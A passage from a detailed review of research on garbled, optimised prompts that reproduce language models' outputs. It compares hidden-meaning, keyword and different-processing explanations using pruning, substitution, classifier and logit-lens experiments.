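Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of pushing the search towards readable text. With a penalty for improbable prompts, the search came closer than the ordinary version on 53 per cent of the requests. With a smaller, English vocabulary, it did so on 56 per cent. Neither improvement was statistically significant. In the later version of the paper, the penalty did worse, and the search without it came closer on 70 per cent of the requests. Supporters of the meaning view can reasonably say that if Vicuna needed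 well-formed English, these constraints should have helped. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers tuned the penalty's strength only a little and each variant had its own randomly chosen starting text. On the question about atomic weapons, the penalised search started from the suggestion at 6.3 nats and reached 0.7, while the ordinary search started at 28.3 and reached 4.4. That difference may come more from the starting text than from the penalty.

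Another doubt is whether Melamed and colleagues measured the distances on the same answers they used in the search. A search that tests many strings on the same 100 answers will tend to pick one that suits those answers by luck, so a fair measurement needs fresh ones. They specify a fresh set of 100 answers for their soft prompts, but not for the strings of tokens. If they reused the answers from the search, the distances for garbled strings are somewhat too low. The error is probably much smaller than the gap between 4.3 and 14.0 nats, because a string of ten or so tokens can't be fitted very closely to 100 particular answers, but it could easily account for a gap like the one between 4.7 and 5.3.

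The search did not work as well everywhere. When Melamed and colleagues applied it to 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the average distance was 18.1 nats on Pythia-1B and 21.0 on Pythia-2.8B. Two years later, Melamed and colleagues ran it on 17 newer or smaller open models, none larger than three billion parameters, with 1,200 prompts for each. They stopped each search once it reached 5 nats and counted any string within 10 nats as a success. The search succeeded on 96 per cent of the prompts for the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but on only 44 per cent for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This standard is loose, since at 10 nats a typical answer is about 22,000 times less probable under the garbled string than under the original prompt. Garbled near-equivalents therefore exist for models other than Vicuna, but how often a search finds one varies a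 great deal.

### Questions the search never saw

The distances concern answers the search was trying to reproduce. Duan and colleagues designed a harder test. They took the strings their search had optimised for translation back into the original text, used them as background information, and asked ordinary questions the search had not used.

To prevent the models from answering from memory, the team had GPT-3.5 generate 1,000 short statements about companies and people that don't exist. They grouped these by topic and kept 100 varied ones. In one statement, a company called EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative. The questions are which company launched the initiative and what EcoGardens launched, and a program checks the model's answers for the right keywords. The other test used 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. The answers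 to these problems are not in the text, so a model can't copy them.

The main baseline was the search's starting text, which was the original words in random order with exclamation marks inserted. The table gives the share of correct answers for the two models used in the search.

| Test and model | Readable text | Shuffled words | Garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
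| Invented facts, Vicuna-7B | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Invented facts, average | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic, Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Vicuna-7B | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic, average | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

On invented facts, the garbled texts did almost as well as the readable ones. The comparison with shuffled words is the best evidence for the meaning view. The shuffled text contains every word of the original but produced far fewer correct answers, so the search must have added something useful. When the researchers presented the garbled text first, had the model reply "OK, got it", and then asked the question, the averages barely changed (0.91 and 0.32). Chat training can't be the whole explanation, because the base version of Mistral-7B, which lacks it, solved 38 per cent of the garbled arithmetic problems after seeing eight readable examples, compared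 with 71 per cent of the readable ones.

It is less clear what the search added. The search rewarded strings that a model could restore when asked to translate them, so it may have found tokens that signal that a text needs decoding. The garbled version of the EcoGardens statement, for example, contains "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse". Such signals would explain why the garbled version works better than shuffled words, even if the individual tokens have no hidden meaning, but Duan and colleagues did not test this.

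The questions about invented facts are also very easy. The garbled statement still contains "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative". A person asked which company launched a sustainable packaging initiative would spot the name at once, since the question supplies everything else. Duan and colleagues did not give people the test, so the high scores don't show that the models understand something people would miss.

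The researchers accept that their strings inevitably keep some of the original words. They tried to avoid this by starting the search from other text and barring the original tokens, but report that the results were much worse. This is the study's most telling result against the claim that models and people read different things. If the strings encoded the statement in a language of their own, the search should have worked without the English words.

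The limits are clearer in arithmetic problems, because solving them requires knowing how the numbers relate. In one problem, Carly collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14, which makes 49 arms. The garbled version keeps all three numbers in their original order but loses the grammar that connects them to the animals. Across the test, garbling cut average accuracy from 0.74 to 0.31. Duan and colleagues attribute the drop to longer texts, which are harder for the search to encode, and to the reasoning that the problems require. But the models solved most of the readable versions, which require the same reasoning, so much of the loss must come from the garbling.

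When the researchers asked the models to translate garbled text into natural language, the models reproduced the exact original for 66 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 56 per cent of the invented statements. Yet the models did worse at answering questions about the arithmetic texts. Information that a model can recover when asked to translate may not be available to it when it has to solve a problem.

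Duan and colleagues also tested whether keywords would work as well as the garbled versions. They kept only the 30, 50 or 70 per cent of tokens with the most influence on the model. Mistral-7B then solved at most 18 per cent of the arithmetic problems, compared with 42 per cent for the garbled versions. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears that the garbled strings hold more than keywords, because the deletions could remove numbers needed to solve a problem. The 70 per cent version of Carly's problem, for example, leaves out the number 14, which makes it impossible to solve. A fairer test would keep all the numbers.

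### Learning from garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues then asked whether models can learn from such text. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, which developers use for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Many of the instructions were too long for the search, so the team first had GPT-4 shorten them. They then garbled the shortened instructions, left the answers in ordinary English, and fine-tuned three base models on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models with the readable short instructions, with an equal number of random tokens, and with no instructions.

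GPT-4o then compared replies from models trained on garbled instructions with replies from models trained on readable ones. The models trained on garbled instructions won 49.8 per cent of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2 for Llama-3-70B, where 50 per cent would be a tie. Models trained on random or empty instructions did much worse.

The differences are smaller on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers. The table shows the overall scores by type of training instruction.

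| Model | Readable | Garbled | Empty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

The column for empty instructions makes the near-tie between readable and garbled ones less impressive. A model can learn a good deal about how to answer from the answers alone, so equal scores don't mean that it understood the instructions. For the two smaller models, training with garbled instructions raised scores only 0.02 to 0.03 above training with empty ones. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B even did best after training with empty instructions (0.579) and worst with readable ones (0.545), so those questions can't show whether a model learned anything from garbled instructions. Gemma-2-9B also did best with empty instructions on the arithmetic problems in MixEval,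 scoring 0.715, compared with 0.675 for readable ones and 0.545 for garbled ones.

The results for Llama-3-70B are better evidence for the meaning view. The model scored 0.117 higher with garbled instructions than with empty ones, and only 0.012 lower than with readable ones. The garbled instructions evidently contained some information the model could use to match answers to requests.

In a final experiment, Duan and colleagues garbled 1,333 arithmetic problems from GSM8K for training and 654 for testing. They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the garbled training problems, using several worked solutions to each. The models then solved 31.8 per cent of the garbled test problems on average. They solved 20.6 per cent after training on readable problems instead, 14.5 per cent after training with empty ones and 11.9 per cent after training with random tokens.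 The researchers conclude that garbled texts share patterns that a model can learn and apply to new examples.

The same result counts against the idea that a model already treats readable and garbled text as equivalent. If it did, practice on the readable problems should have helped about as much as practice on the garbled ones. The 11-point gap suggests that the models had to learn to handle garbled text, perhaps by learning which tokens to ignore.

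Neither training experiment included a comparison with instructions made of shuffled words or well-chosen keywords. That comparison matters because garbled instructions, unlike random tokens, still contain words from the original request. The models may have learned from hidden features of the strings or simply from the ordinary words left in them. Rakotonirina and colleagues give much of the credit to those words.

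## The view that keywords and the last token do the work

Rakotonirina and colleagues argue that garbled strings in general work largely through a few keywords, which supply the topic, and the last token, which leads naturally into the continuation. They argue that much of the rest hardly matters. Their search found the string "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", which Pythia-6.9B continues with "to sell it to pay off her debts". Here "painting", "creditors" and "Anne" supply the topic, and "to" naturally follows "decides". If the researchers are right, we don't need a hidden language to explain the strings.

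To test the idea, they deleted, swapped and reordered tokens in strings that worked. Their main results come from the 208 ten-token strings for Pythia-6.9B, each reproducing the model's continuation of a Wikipedia passage. The passages average 39 tokens and the continuations about eight. A deletion or swap counts as harmless only if the model still writes exactly the same continuation.

### Deleting tokens

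The researchers pruned each string greedily. They tried deleting each token in turn, kept a shorter version that still produced the same continuation (choosing at random if there were several), and started again from that version. They stopped when every deletion changed the continuation. This shortened 73 per cent of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average, and removed about 19 per cent of the tokens across all the strings. The string that produces the film critic's verdict loses half its tokens, leaving "pulls Ryan critics embry" and the opening quotation mark.

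Some spare tokens are to be expected, since the search had to fill all ten slots. In line with this, 47 per cent of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, pieces of code or other non-linguistic material, compared with 24 per cent of the tokens that remained. Words such as "British", "King" and "led" typically remained, while words such as "was", "for" and "The" were typically deleted.

Pruning shortened 86 per cent of the strings for Pythia-12B and 60 per cent for OLMo-7B, another open research model, but only 27 per cent for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions.

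### The link to the continuation

Pruning almost never removed the last token. To find out why, Rakotonirina and colleagues looked up pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile, Pythia's training data. Most pairs inside the garbled strings never occur there, but the pair of the string's last token and the continuation's first token is about as frequent as pairs in natural text. One string ends in "metropolitan", and the model continues with "area was still in its infancy". Another ends in "technical", followed by "skills to protect herself and others".

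This fits the last position's role in predicting the next token. The task also encourages it, because the Wikipedia passages stop mid-sentence. The target may begin with words like "of which would come from the Treasury", so the search has to find a last token that can come before them.

A token's closeness to the predicted word seems to matter even in models that don't read from left to right. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) optimised five-token prompts that make a model fill in a missing fact, such as a person's birthplace. BERT uses the text on both sides of a blank, but its accuracy fell far more when they deleted the prompt's last token, which was next to the blank, than when they deleted any other.

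The last-token explanation can't apply in the same form to the star string and the other strings for Vicuna, because the last tokens before the answer belong to the chat template and are the same for the readable request and the garbled string. Anything that distinguishes one request from another must come from earlier tokens.

### Equivalent sets

Deletion is a crude test, because a token may be necessary without having to be that particular token. Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore took the pruned strings and replaced each token in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. The substitutes that leave the continuation unchanged form the token's equivalent set. If c(p) is the continuation of the string p₁, …, p_n, the equivalent set at position i is

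E_i = {v : c(p₁, …, p_{i−1}, v, p_{i+1}, …, p_n) = c(p)}.

Each member of the set is an invariance, because swapping it in leaves the most likely continuation unchanged. Together, the sets for all positions show which single swaps in that string, among the tokens tested, don't change the most likely continuation. But two swaps that have no effect separately may change the continuation when combined, and a token's substitutes in one string may not work in another.

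About 76 per cent of the tokens had at least one substitute. The mean number of substitutes per token was 303 but the median was 15, so a minority of tokens had most of the substitutes. The median was 9 for word-like tokens and 73.5 for non-linguistic tokens.

The researchers call a token a keyword if few other tokens can replace it and a filler if many can. In their examples, the cutoff is 50 substitutes. The substitutes for a keyword are usually related to it in meaning. "Irish" can replace "Ireland" in one string, and "Iran" can replace "Tehran" in another. Often the relation is loose, as when "then" replaces "before", or "meeting" and "leaving" replace "forming". The substitutes for a filler are mostly word fragments, numbers and names such as "Moore", "Brown" and "Smith". Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that some strings need a number or a name but that it doesn't matter which.

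The word "filler" can mislead. Non-linguistic tokens had the largest sets, with 512 substitutes on average, but about 95 per cent of the tokens tried in their place still changed the continuation. A filler is also necessary, since pruning had already removed every token that could be dropped without effect. The experiments don't show what a filler contributes. It may keep other tokens apart, or simply not disturb them.

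Swaps in the string about Anne's painting changed the story. When the researchers replaced "creditors" with a pair of brackets, the story no longer mentioned debts, and the model wrote that Anne decides "to take a break from her work and go for a walk". When they replaced "Anne" with the fragment "Im", the painting was still for sale, but now "to a wealthy collector".

Some swaps carry over into the continuation even more directly. Replacing "mushrooms" with "face" in one string changes "the color of the mushroom" to "the color of the face" in the continuation. Changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" turns "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada". Rakotonirina and colleagues see this as a trace of compositionality, the property that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts.

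To check that these examples were not flukes, they collected the swaps that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3 per cent of the total, and compared meanings using word vectors from a separate program. The substitute was closer to the new word than to the old one in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for the original token. The tendency is in the expected direction, but it is weak and was measured only on the small share of swaps that changed a single word.

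Duan and colleagues found further evidence that keywords matter in their garbled arithmetic problems. They removed each token in turn and measured how far this moved the last layer's hidden state at the final position in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing a token that also appears in the original, readable problem usually moved it more than removing other tokens. Because their search started from the words of the original problem, the result shows that the model relies on those words when they are present, but not that every garbled string needs them.

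### Can people pick out the important tokens?

If the strings are partly intelligible, people should be able to tell which tokens matter. The four researchers who ran the pruning tests labelled 1,971 tokens as important or unimportant for the continuation. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes. For the unimportant tokens, the paper's main text gives a median of 15, but its detailed results give 35. I think 35 is more plausible, because the median for all tokens is 15.

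On a sample of 50 tokens, all four gave the same label 63 per cent of the time, and at least three agreed 90 per cent of the time. Coin flips would have given 12.5 and 62.5 per cent, so they clearly shared some sense of what matters.

But this is a weak test of whether people can read the strings. The annotators had designed the study, and they saw the continuation while labelling. Anyone who knows that the model wrote about selling a painting to pay off debts can pick out "painting" and "creditors". Predicting the continuation from the string alone, or choosing it from several candidates, would be much harder, and the researchers didn't test people on either task.

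### The same edits on ordinary text

In the study's most important experiment, a control, Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned the original Wikipedia passages in the same way. They could shorten more than 99 per cent of them without changing the continuation, and removed 61 per cent of the tokens on average. One passage ends "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and Pythia-6.9B continues with "of which would come from the Treasury". The continuation is the same when "the Government for" is deleted. Pruning also removed some of the last ten tokens from 95 per cent of passages, so the deletions were not confined to the distant start.

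The table compares the average share of tokens that pruning removed from the two kinds of prompt.

| Model | Garbled strings | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 12% | 57% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19% | 61% |
| Pythia-12B | 29% | 63% |
| OLMo-1B | 12% | 61% |
| OLMo-7B | 12% | 62% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 4% | 54% |

The other tests gave similar results on natural text. The last token was again by far the hardest to remove, even more so than in the garbled strings. In the pruned passages, keywords had a few related substitutes, while fillers had many unrelated ones.

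The Wikipedia passages also tolerate such edits, and nobody optimised them, so much of the tolerance must come from how the models process text. It cannot all be a side effect of the search leaving useless tokens in spare slots. This would also help explain why the search produces gibberish. If a suitable last token and some keywords are often enough to fix the continuation of ordinary text, a loss that measures only the continuation won't make the search add grammar.

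In the table, OLMo-7B-Instruct's garbled strings had almost no spare tokens, but its Wikipedia passages had nearly as many as those of the other models. The model is therefore not unusually sensitive to deletions. More likely, good strings for it are harder to find, so the search needed nearly all ten slots.

The figure of 61 per cent comes from a search for harmless deletions, so it doesn't show that most of the input has no effect on the model's output. To remove 24 tokens from a 39-token passage, greedy pruning tries up to 675 shortened versions and keeps only those that preserve the continuation. A harmless set of deletions exists for almost every passage, but deleting the same number of tokens at random would probably change most continuations.

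*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing punctuation, articles and other very common words from test questions, without using the model's output to choose the deletions, consistently lowered models' performance. Performance fell even when GPT-4o removed only the tokens it judged safe to delete without changing the meaning. So tokens that look dispensable to a reader or to another model can still affect performance.

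O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, had earlier tested which words in a long text help a model predict what comes next. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture on Wikipedia. They altered a block of 512 tokens, left the text after it intact, and measured how much of the block's predictive value was lost. For the 256 tokens after the block, keeping only its nouns lost 20 per cent of that value, and keeping only nouns and verbs lost 13 per cent. Shuffling the words within groups of three lost 14 per cent, while shuffling all the words lost 41 per cent. Most of the useful information was therefore in content words and their local order, much as the keyword view would predict.

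However, these models had been trained on text with the same alterations. When O'Connor and Andreas made the alterations only at test time, deleting words did much more damage. Pythia, too, is given garbled strings that it wasn't trained on. The experiment shows that keywords contain most of the information a model could use, but it doesn't show that a model without that training can do without the other words.

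### Influence scores and rare tokens

The tests so far ask only whether the continuation stays the same. In their 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues measured the effect of each token on the whole output distribution. The influence score of token i in prompt p is

s_i = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ),

where p₋ᵢ is the prompt without that token. Besides the 17 open models, they used a small model of their own, trained on simple stories for young children. Its vocabulary consists of whole words, so its garbled strings contain no word fragments.

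In most prompts, both optimised and readable, one token had far more influence than any other, and the lower-ranked tokens had little. The table gives the highest scores, in nats, for two pairs.

| Prompt | Highest influence scores |
|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | full stop 14.8, "Tom" 7.7, "played" 2.1 |
| Its garbled twin | full stop 16.2, "Bee" 2.8, "dancers" 0.7 |
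| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | full stop 4.0, "Construct" 2.0, "book" 1.7 |
| Its garbled twin | closing punctuation 3.7, "URL" 2.7, a colon with asterisks 0.8 |

Punctuation was the most common kind of top-ranked token, and nouns were the largest group overall. Melamed and colleagues consider the results consistent with the view that garbled strings are mostly filler.

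But a token can have a high score without being a keyword. Without its full stop, the sentence about Tom is unfinished, and the model will probably continue it instead of starting a new one. That makes almost every original continuation less probable, whatever its topic. The punctuation is also usually the last token, so the scores don't show how much of the effect comes from punctuation and how much from position. And the keywords are not always the ones a reader would choose. In the garbled version of the sentence about Tom, "Bee" and "dancers" have more influence than "Tom".

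How much punctuation matters also depends on the model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on punctuation tokens and found that in several layers of GPT-2 they were both necessary and sufficient to preserve performance. This held far less in DeepSeek and not at all in Gemma.

In one respect, the garbled strings are plainly unlike ordinary text. For the story model and Pythia-1.4B, Melamed and colleagues could look up how often each token occurs in the training data, and the garbled strings relied much more on rare tokens. (They suspect that models have learned too little about such tokens, which might make them attractive to the search.)

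The garbled strings also use their tokens more evenly. In ordinary text, a few tokens such as "the" and the comma make up a large share of the total. Normalised entropy measures how even the distribution is. If token v accounts for a share q_v of all the tokens, and there are K different tokens, it is

−Σ_v q_v ln q_v / ln K.

The result is 1 if all K tokens are equally common, and lower if a few dominate. For the story model, it was 0.90 for garbled strings and 0.71 for readable prompts. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.93 and 0.80. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would score close to 1, so by this measure the garbled strings are closer to random text than to English. This doesn't refute the keyword view, because a string's effect could come from two or three ordinary words among many arbitrary ones. But it does mean that any resemblance to ordinary text is in how the model uses the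 strings rather than in which tokens they contain.

### More than a bag of keywords

The continuation a model gives to a garbled string depends on the order of the string's tokens, including those before the last. Rakotonirina and colleagues had expected the string to work roughly like a last token plus a collection of keywords whose order doesn't matter. They shuffled each string ten times and compared the new continuations with the original using BLEU, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for texts with few words and phrases in common. The average score was 0.03 when they shuffled all the tokens and only 0.06 when they kept the last token in place.

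BLEU can give short texts low scores even when their meaning changes little. For one string, a swap changed "skills to protect herself and others" to "skills to protect the user from harm", which scores only 0.15 although the meaning is similar. Still, averages of 0.03 and 0.06 indicate that little of the original wording remained.

Part of the damage may come from breaking up short sequences that belong together, such as the pieces of a split word. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at pairs of neighbouring tokens in the strings, keeping those pairs that also occur side by side in the Pile, in either order. The order in the string was the more common one in 60.5 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance, so the strings have only a little natural local order.

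Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues had already found in 2023 that order matters. Their five-token prompts kept only 23 to 36 per cent of their accuracy when shuffled. Some of the prompts read somewhat like sentences, such as one that puts "teaches modelling frescoes downtown in" between a person and a place.

It is less clear whether garbled prompts depend on order more than readable ones do. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) compared the two by having RoBERTa-large judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of questions, shuffling optimised prompts lowered accuracy from 68.3 to 54.2 per cent, while shuffling handwritten ones lowered it only from 95.1 to 92.7 per cent. The comparison is uneven because they had fine-tuned the whole model for the handwritten prompt. That model hardly needed the prompt, since it still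 scored 94.6 per cent after they deleted it.

In their evil-twins paper, Melamed and colleagues measured how much shuffling each prompt changed the model's output distribution. For every Pythia model they tested, the readable prompt was more sensitive to order than its garbled twin in essentially all pairs. For Vicuna the two were about equally sensitive, and for Mistral-7B the garbled prompt was more sensitive in 75 per cent of pairs. So although shuffling badly damages Pythia's garbled prompts, this doesn't show that they are especially fragile. Pruned Wikipedia passages did no better in the BLEU test, averaging 0.02 and 0.03.

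The same paper contains the most direct evidence against the idea that some tokens are filler. Melamed and colleagues noticed that their garbled prompts seemed to mix relevant words with tokens that a model could ignore. They tested this by replacing each of the first six tokens in turn with a special token for unknown text and measuring how much the output distribution changed. The change was generally larger for garbled prompts than for readable ones. In the Pythia models, Vicuna and Microsoft's small Phi-2 model, nearly every token tested in the garbled prompts had some effect. The researchers concluded that the filler hypothesis was wrong.

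Rakotonirina and colleagues reply that testing a single replacement token is too coarse, since a token may have hundreds of harmless replacements even if one is disruptive. The two studies also use different standards of sameness, so a token can be filler in one test and matter in the other. In both studies, garbled strings tolerated changes less well than ordinary text. Pruning removed a much smaller share of their tokens, and replacing a token was usually more disruptive.

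## The view that equal outputs come from different internal processing

A third view is that a readable prompt and its garbled version lead to the same output through different internal processing. The other two explanations assume that a model processes both in much the same way, either by recovering the meaning or by relying on keywords. On the third view, Vicuna's output would be the same for the star request and its garbled version, but the hidden states before it would differ.

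Evil twins could produce equal outputs through different internal processing, because the search for them compares only the outputs. Unlike the search for model metamers, it does not constrain the hidden states.

### Different units for the same task

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared what happens inside two older open models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, when they retrieve facts in response to different kinds of prompt. Each task covered one kind of fact, such as the continent a place belongs to, and had several templates into which the researchers inserted names such as Lavoisier Island. The handwritten templates were close paraphrases of one another, and one of them put "belongs to the continent of" after the place's name. The garbled templates were five-token strings found with AutoPrompt, such as "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". The researchers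 also trained soft prompts of five vectors each.

The comparison used the models' feed-forward units. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, and its units are the intermediate numbers it computes. Other researchers had found that some of these units hold particular facts. Kervadec and colleagues counted a unit as active for a template if its value was above zero for more than 20 per cent of the names. They then calculated

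overlap = 100 × (units active for both templates) / (units active for at least one).

Average overlaps ranged from 33 to 66 between templates of the same kind, and from 13 to 26 between templates of different kinds. If two templates activate the same number of units, an overlap of 26 means that they share about 41 per cent of those units, and an overlap of 66 about 80 per cent.

A simple linear classifier could also distinguish the kinds of template using the units in any single layer. The researchers trained it on some tasks and tested it on others, so it could not rely on the topic. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions, provides weaker evidence. In OPT-350m, the largest 34.4 per cent of attention values made up nine-tenths of the total for handwritten templates, while the largest 30.0 per cent did so for garbled ones. In OPT-1.3b the figures were 30.8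 and 28.7 per cent, a small gap compared with the variation among templates of the same kind.

These experiments are seriously weak evidence about equal outputs, because the outputs were often different. AutoPrompt searches for strings that produce correct answers, not strings that imitate a handwritten prompt. In OPT-1.3b, the garbled templates produced correct answers 46.1 per cent of the time, compared with only 28.8 per cent for the handwritten ones. Some of the difference in activations may reflect this difference in answers.

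Kervadec and colleagues partly address this by checking whether pairs of templates that share more units also give the same answer more often. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

| Pair of templates | OPT-350m | OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Both handwritten | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Both garbled | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| One handwritten, one garbled | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Pairs of handwritten templates that activate more of the same units also tend to give more of the same answers. This correlation almost disappears between handwritten and garbled templates, so a garbled template can agree with a handwritten one without activating more of the same units. We would expect this if the model processed the two kinds differently. But the overlaps in units between the two kinds were all fairly low, and a correlation tends to be weak when one quantity hardly varies. A more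 direct test would compare activations only for names on which both templates gave the same answer.

The researchers also suggest that only readable prompts activate a genuinely linguistic circuit. They looked for influential units that were often active for one kind of template and rarely for the others, and listed the words that activated each unit most. In OPT-350m, the units typical of handwritten templates responded to words such as "noticed" and "really", while those typical of garbled templates responded to programming terms such as "filename" and "json". The evidence is thin because only four units in each model met the criteria for garbled templates. In OPT-1.3b, the four units also responded to many ordinary words, but few function words or inflected verbs. The overlap between kinds of template also tended to be higher in this larger model, so the separation may shrink as models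 get larger.

### Readable prompts can differ inside the model too

Different processing of optimised and readable prompts would be unremarkable if readable prompts for the same task differed from one another just as much. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced how small models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". For each prompt, they identified the circuit: the model components involved and the signals that pass between them.

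In GPT-2 Small, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, it depended more on small changes in wording. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to the language. None of these prompts was optimised, and people would say they all pose the same problem.

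A difference in activations between an unnatural prompt and a readable one is evidence of different internal processing only if it is larger than the differences among readable prompts. In the OPT models, it is larger than the differences among close paraphrases. But a five-token string with an equals sign differs from a sentence in form as well as in readability. A fairer baseline would include readable prompts in unusual forms, such as a line from a table or a question in another language.

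### What a classifier can detect

The garbled prompts in the 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues are better suited to the question, because the search matched each one to a particular readable prompt. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token after every layer and looked for dimensions (single numbers in the vector) that separated the two groups. For dimension j, they calculated

Δ_j = (average of h_j over readable prompts) − (average of h_j over garbled prompts).

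They ranked the dimensions by this difference and trained a linear classifier on the top few at each layer. Even these few dimensions were enough to separate garbled from readable prompts with high accuracy. In a baseline test, classifiers separated one set of readable prompts from another hardly better than chance, so the first result reflects a real difference between garbled and readable prompts.

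The nature of the difference is less clear. At an early layer, the hidden state at the last position still depends mostly on the last token, and garbled strings often end oddly. For example, the readable request for a web address ends in a full stop, while its garbled version for Pythia-1.4B ends in a question mark, a bracket and a full stop. A classifier could do well in such cases by detecting unusual last tokens, and its accuracy would then be little evidence of how the model arrives at its answer.

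Classifiers also did hardly better than chance on the other baseline, which was to separate readable prompts from random ones. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers generated the random prompts, but if they were strings of random tokens, they should have been at least as easy to detect as the optimised strings. Until someone explains this result, it is hard to say whether the classifier detects something particular to optimised prompts.

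The pairs were up to 10 nats apart, so some of the differences in the late layers may also reflect differences in output. Even if the outputs matched exactly, a classifier could probably separate many pairs, because different prompts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state. The more useful question is whether the detectable difference affects what the model does.

### Why a detectable difference may have no effect

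A small example shows how a classifier can succeed on a difference that the model does not use. Suppose that a hidden state consists of two numbers, (a, b), and that the model's score for "yes" is a and its score for "no" is 0. A readable prompt gives the hidden state (2, 1) and a garbled one gives (2, −1). A classifier that looks at the sign of b is always right. Yet both prompts give "yes" the probability

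e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88,

because b plays no part in the calculation. Setting b to zero would defeat the classifier without changing either answer. Setting a to zero would change both answers equally, to 0.5.

Finding out which dimensions matter in a real model requires changing them. Melamed and colleagues set the top-ranked dimensions to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much the ten most likely next tokens changed. They expected this to disrupt garbled prompts more than readable ones, since garbled prompts tend to be more sensitive to changes in their tokens. If garbled prompts worked through a separate mechanism, and the classifier had found it, zeroing these dimensions should have disrupted the garbled prompts and left the readable ones largely intact.

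Zeroing the top-ranked dimensions changed the predictions much more than zeroing random ones, but in most layers the effect was about equally large for readable and garbled prompts. The main exceptions were the first and last layers of some models. The dimensions that distinguish the two groups therefore seem to matter to both, which is possible if their average values differ somewhat between the groups. The group's web summary, *Intriguing properties of language models* (George Washington University), concludes that the evidence doesn't support a simple, dedicated subspace for optimised prompts.

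The same website describes an experiment in which researchers trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting, then used linear classifiers to locate the intermediate results that a sorting program would compute. Removing the directions these classifiers used cut the share of perfectly sorted sequences from 96.8 per cent to zero, so in this case the classifiers had found something the model depended on. A similar removal would be evidence that garbled prompts use a separate mechanism only if it mainly harmed performance on those prompts.

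Zeroing is a crude test, however. Ranking dimensions by the raw difference in averages favours those with large values, which may be important for any text. A separate mechanism could also depend on a combination of many dimensions, none of which stands out individually. Replacing each garbled prompt's values with the average for readable prompts would be more informative, because it would remove the difference between the groups without deleting everything else those dimensions hold. The result is evidence against a simple version of the view, in which a few dimensions carry the garbled prompt's effect, but it doesn't rule out versions in which the effect is spread across many.

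### Predictions that diverge and converge again

The strongest evidence for different internal processing comes from comparing a pair of prompts layer by layer. The usual method is the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to the hidden states of earlier layers to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Melamed and colleagues used it to decode the last token's hidden state after each layer, then calculated the KL divergence between the predictions for the readable and the garbled prompt.

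In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions from the garbled string and the readable prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle ones and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ from early on but also converged late. If the model converted both prompts to the same internal representation and then worked from it, we would expect the predictions to converge earlier and stay together.

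The early similarity in the instruction-trained models may simply come from their chat templates. If the researchers kept the templates, as they did for Vicuna, both prompts ended in the same token, and in the early layers its hidden state would contain little information from the rest of the prompt. Base models have no such template, which would explain why their pairs differ from the start.

The divergence in the middle layers is more interesting, but the logit lens may exaggerate or hide it. Middle layers don't have to store information in the form used by the final decoding step, so two hidden states can decode to different tokens and still have the same effect on later layers. The study also lacks the corresponding curve for readable paraphrases. Two ordinary questions on the same topic might diverge and converge similarly, particularly if the last layers mostly determine the wording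 of the answer.

### Evidence that models restore the readable text

Duan and colleagues also decoded hidden states, but at the positions of the garbled text itself, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They believe models filter out the noise and then rearrange the remaining keywords into their natural order. If so, a model's processing of a garbled string should come to resemble its processing of the original.

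One example is an arithmetic problem about Brandon, who sold 86 geckos last year and twice as many the year before. With the noise removed, the garbled version reads "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". The tokens decoded from inside the model include "He sold" and "sold twice", which are closer to the original order. In another example, the garbled text without its noise is "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", and the decoded tokens end in "receives a salary".

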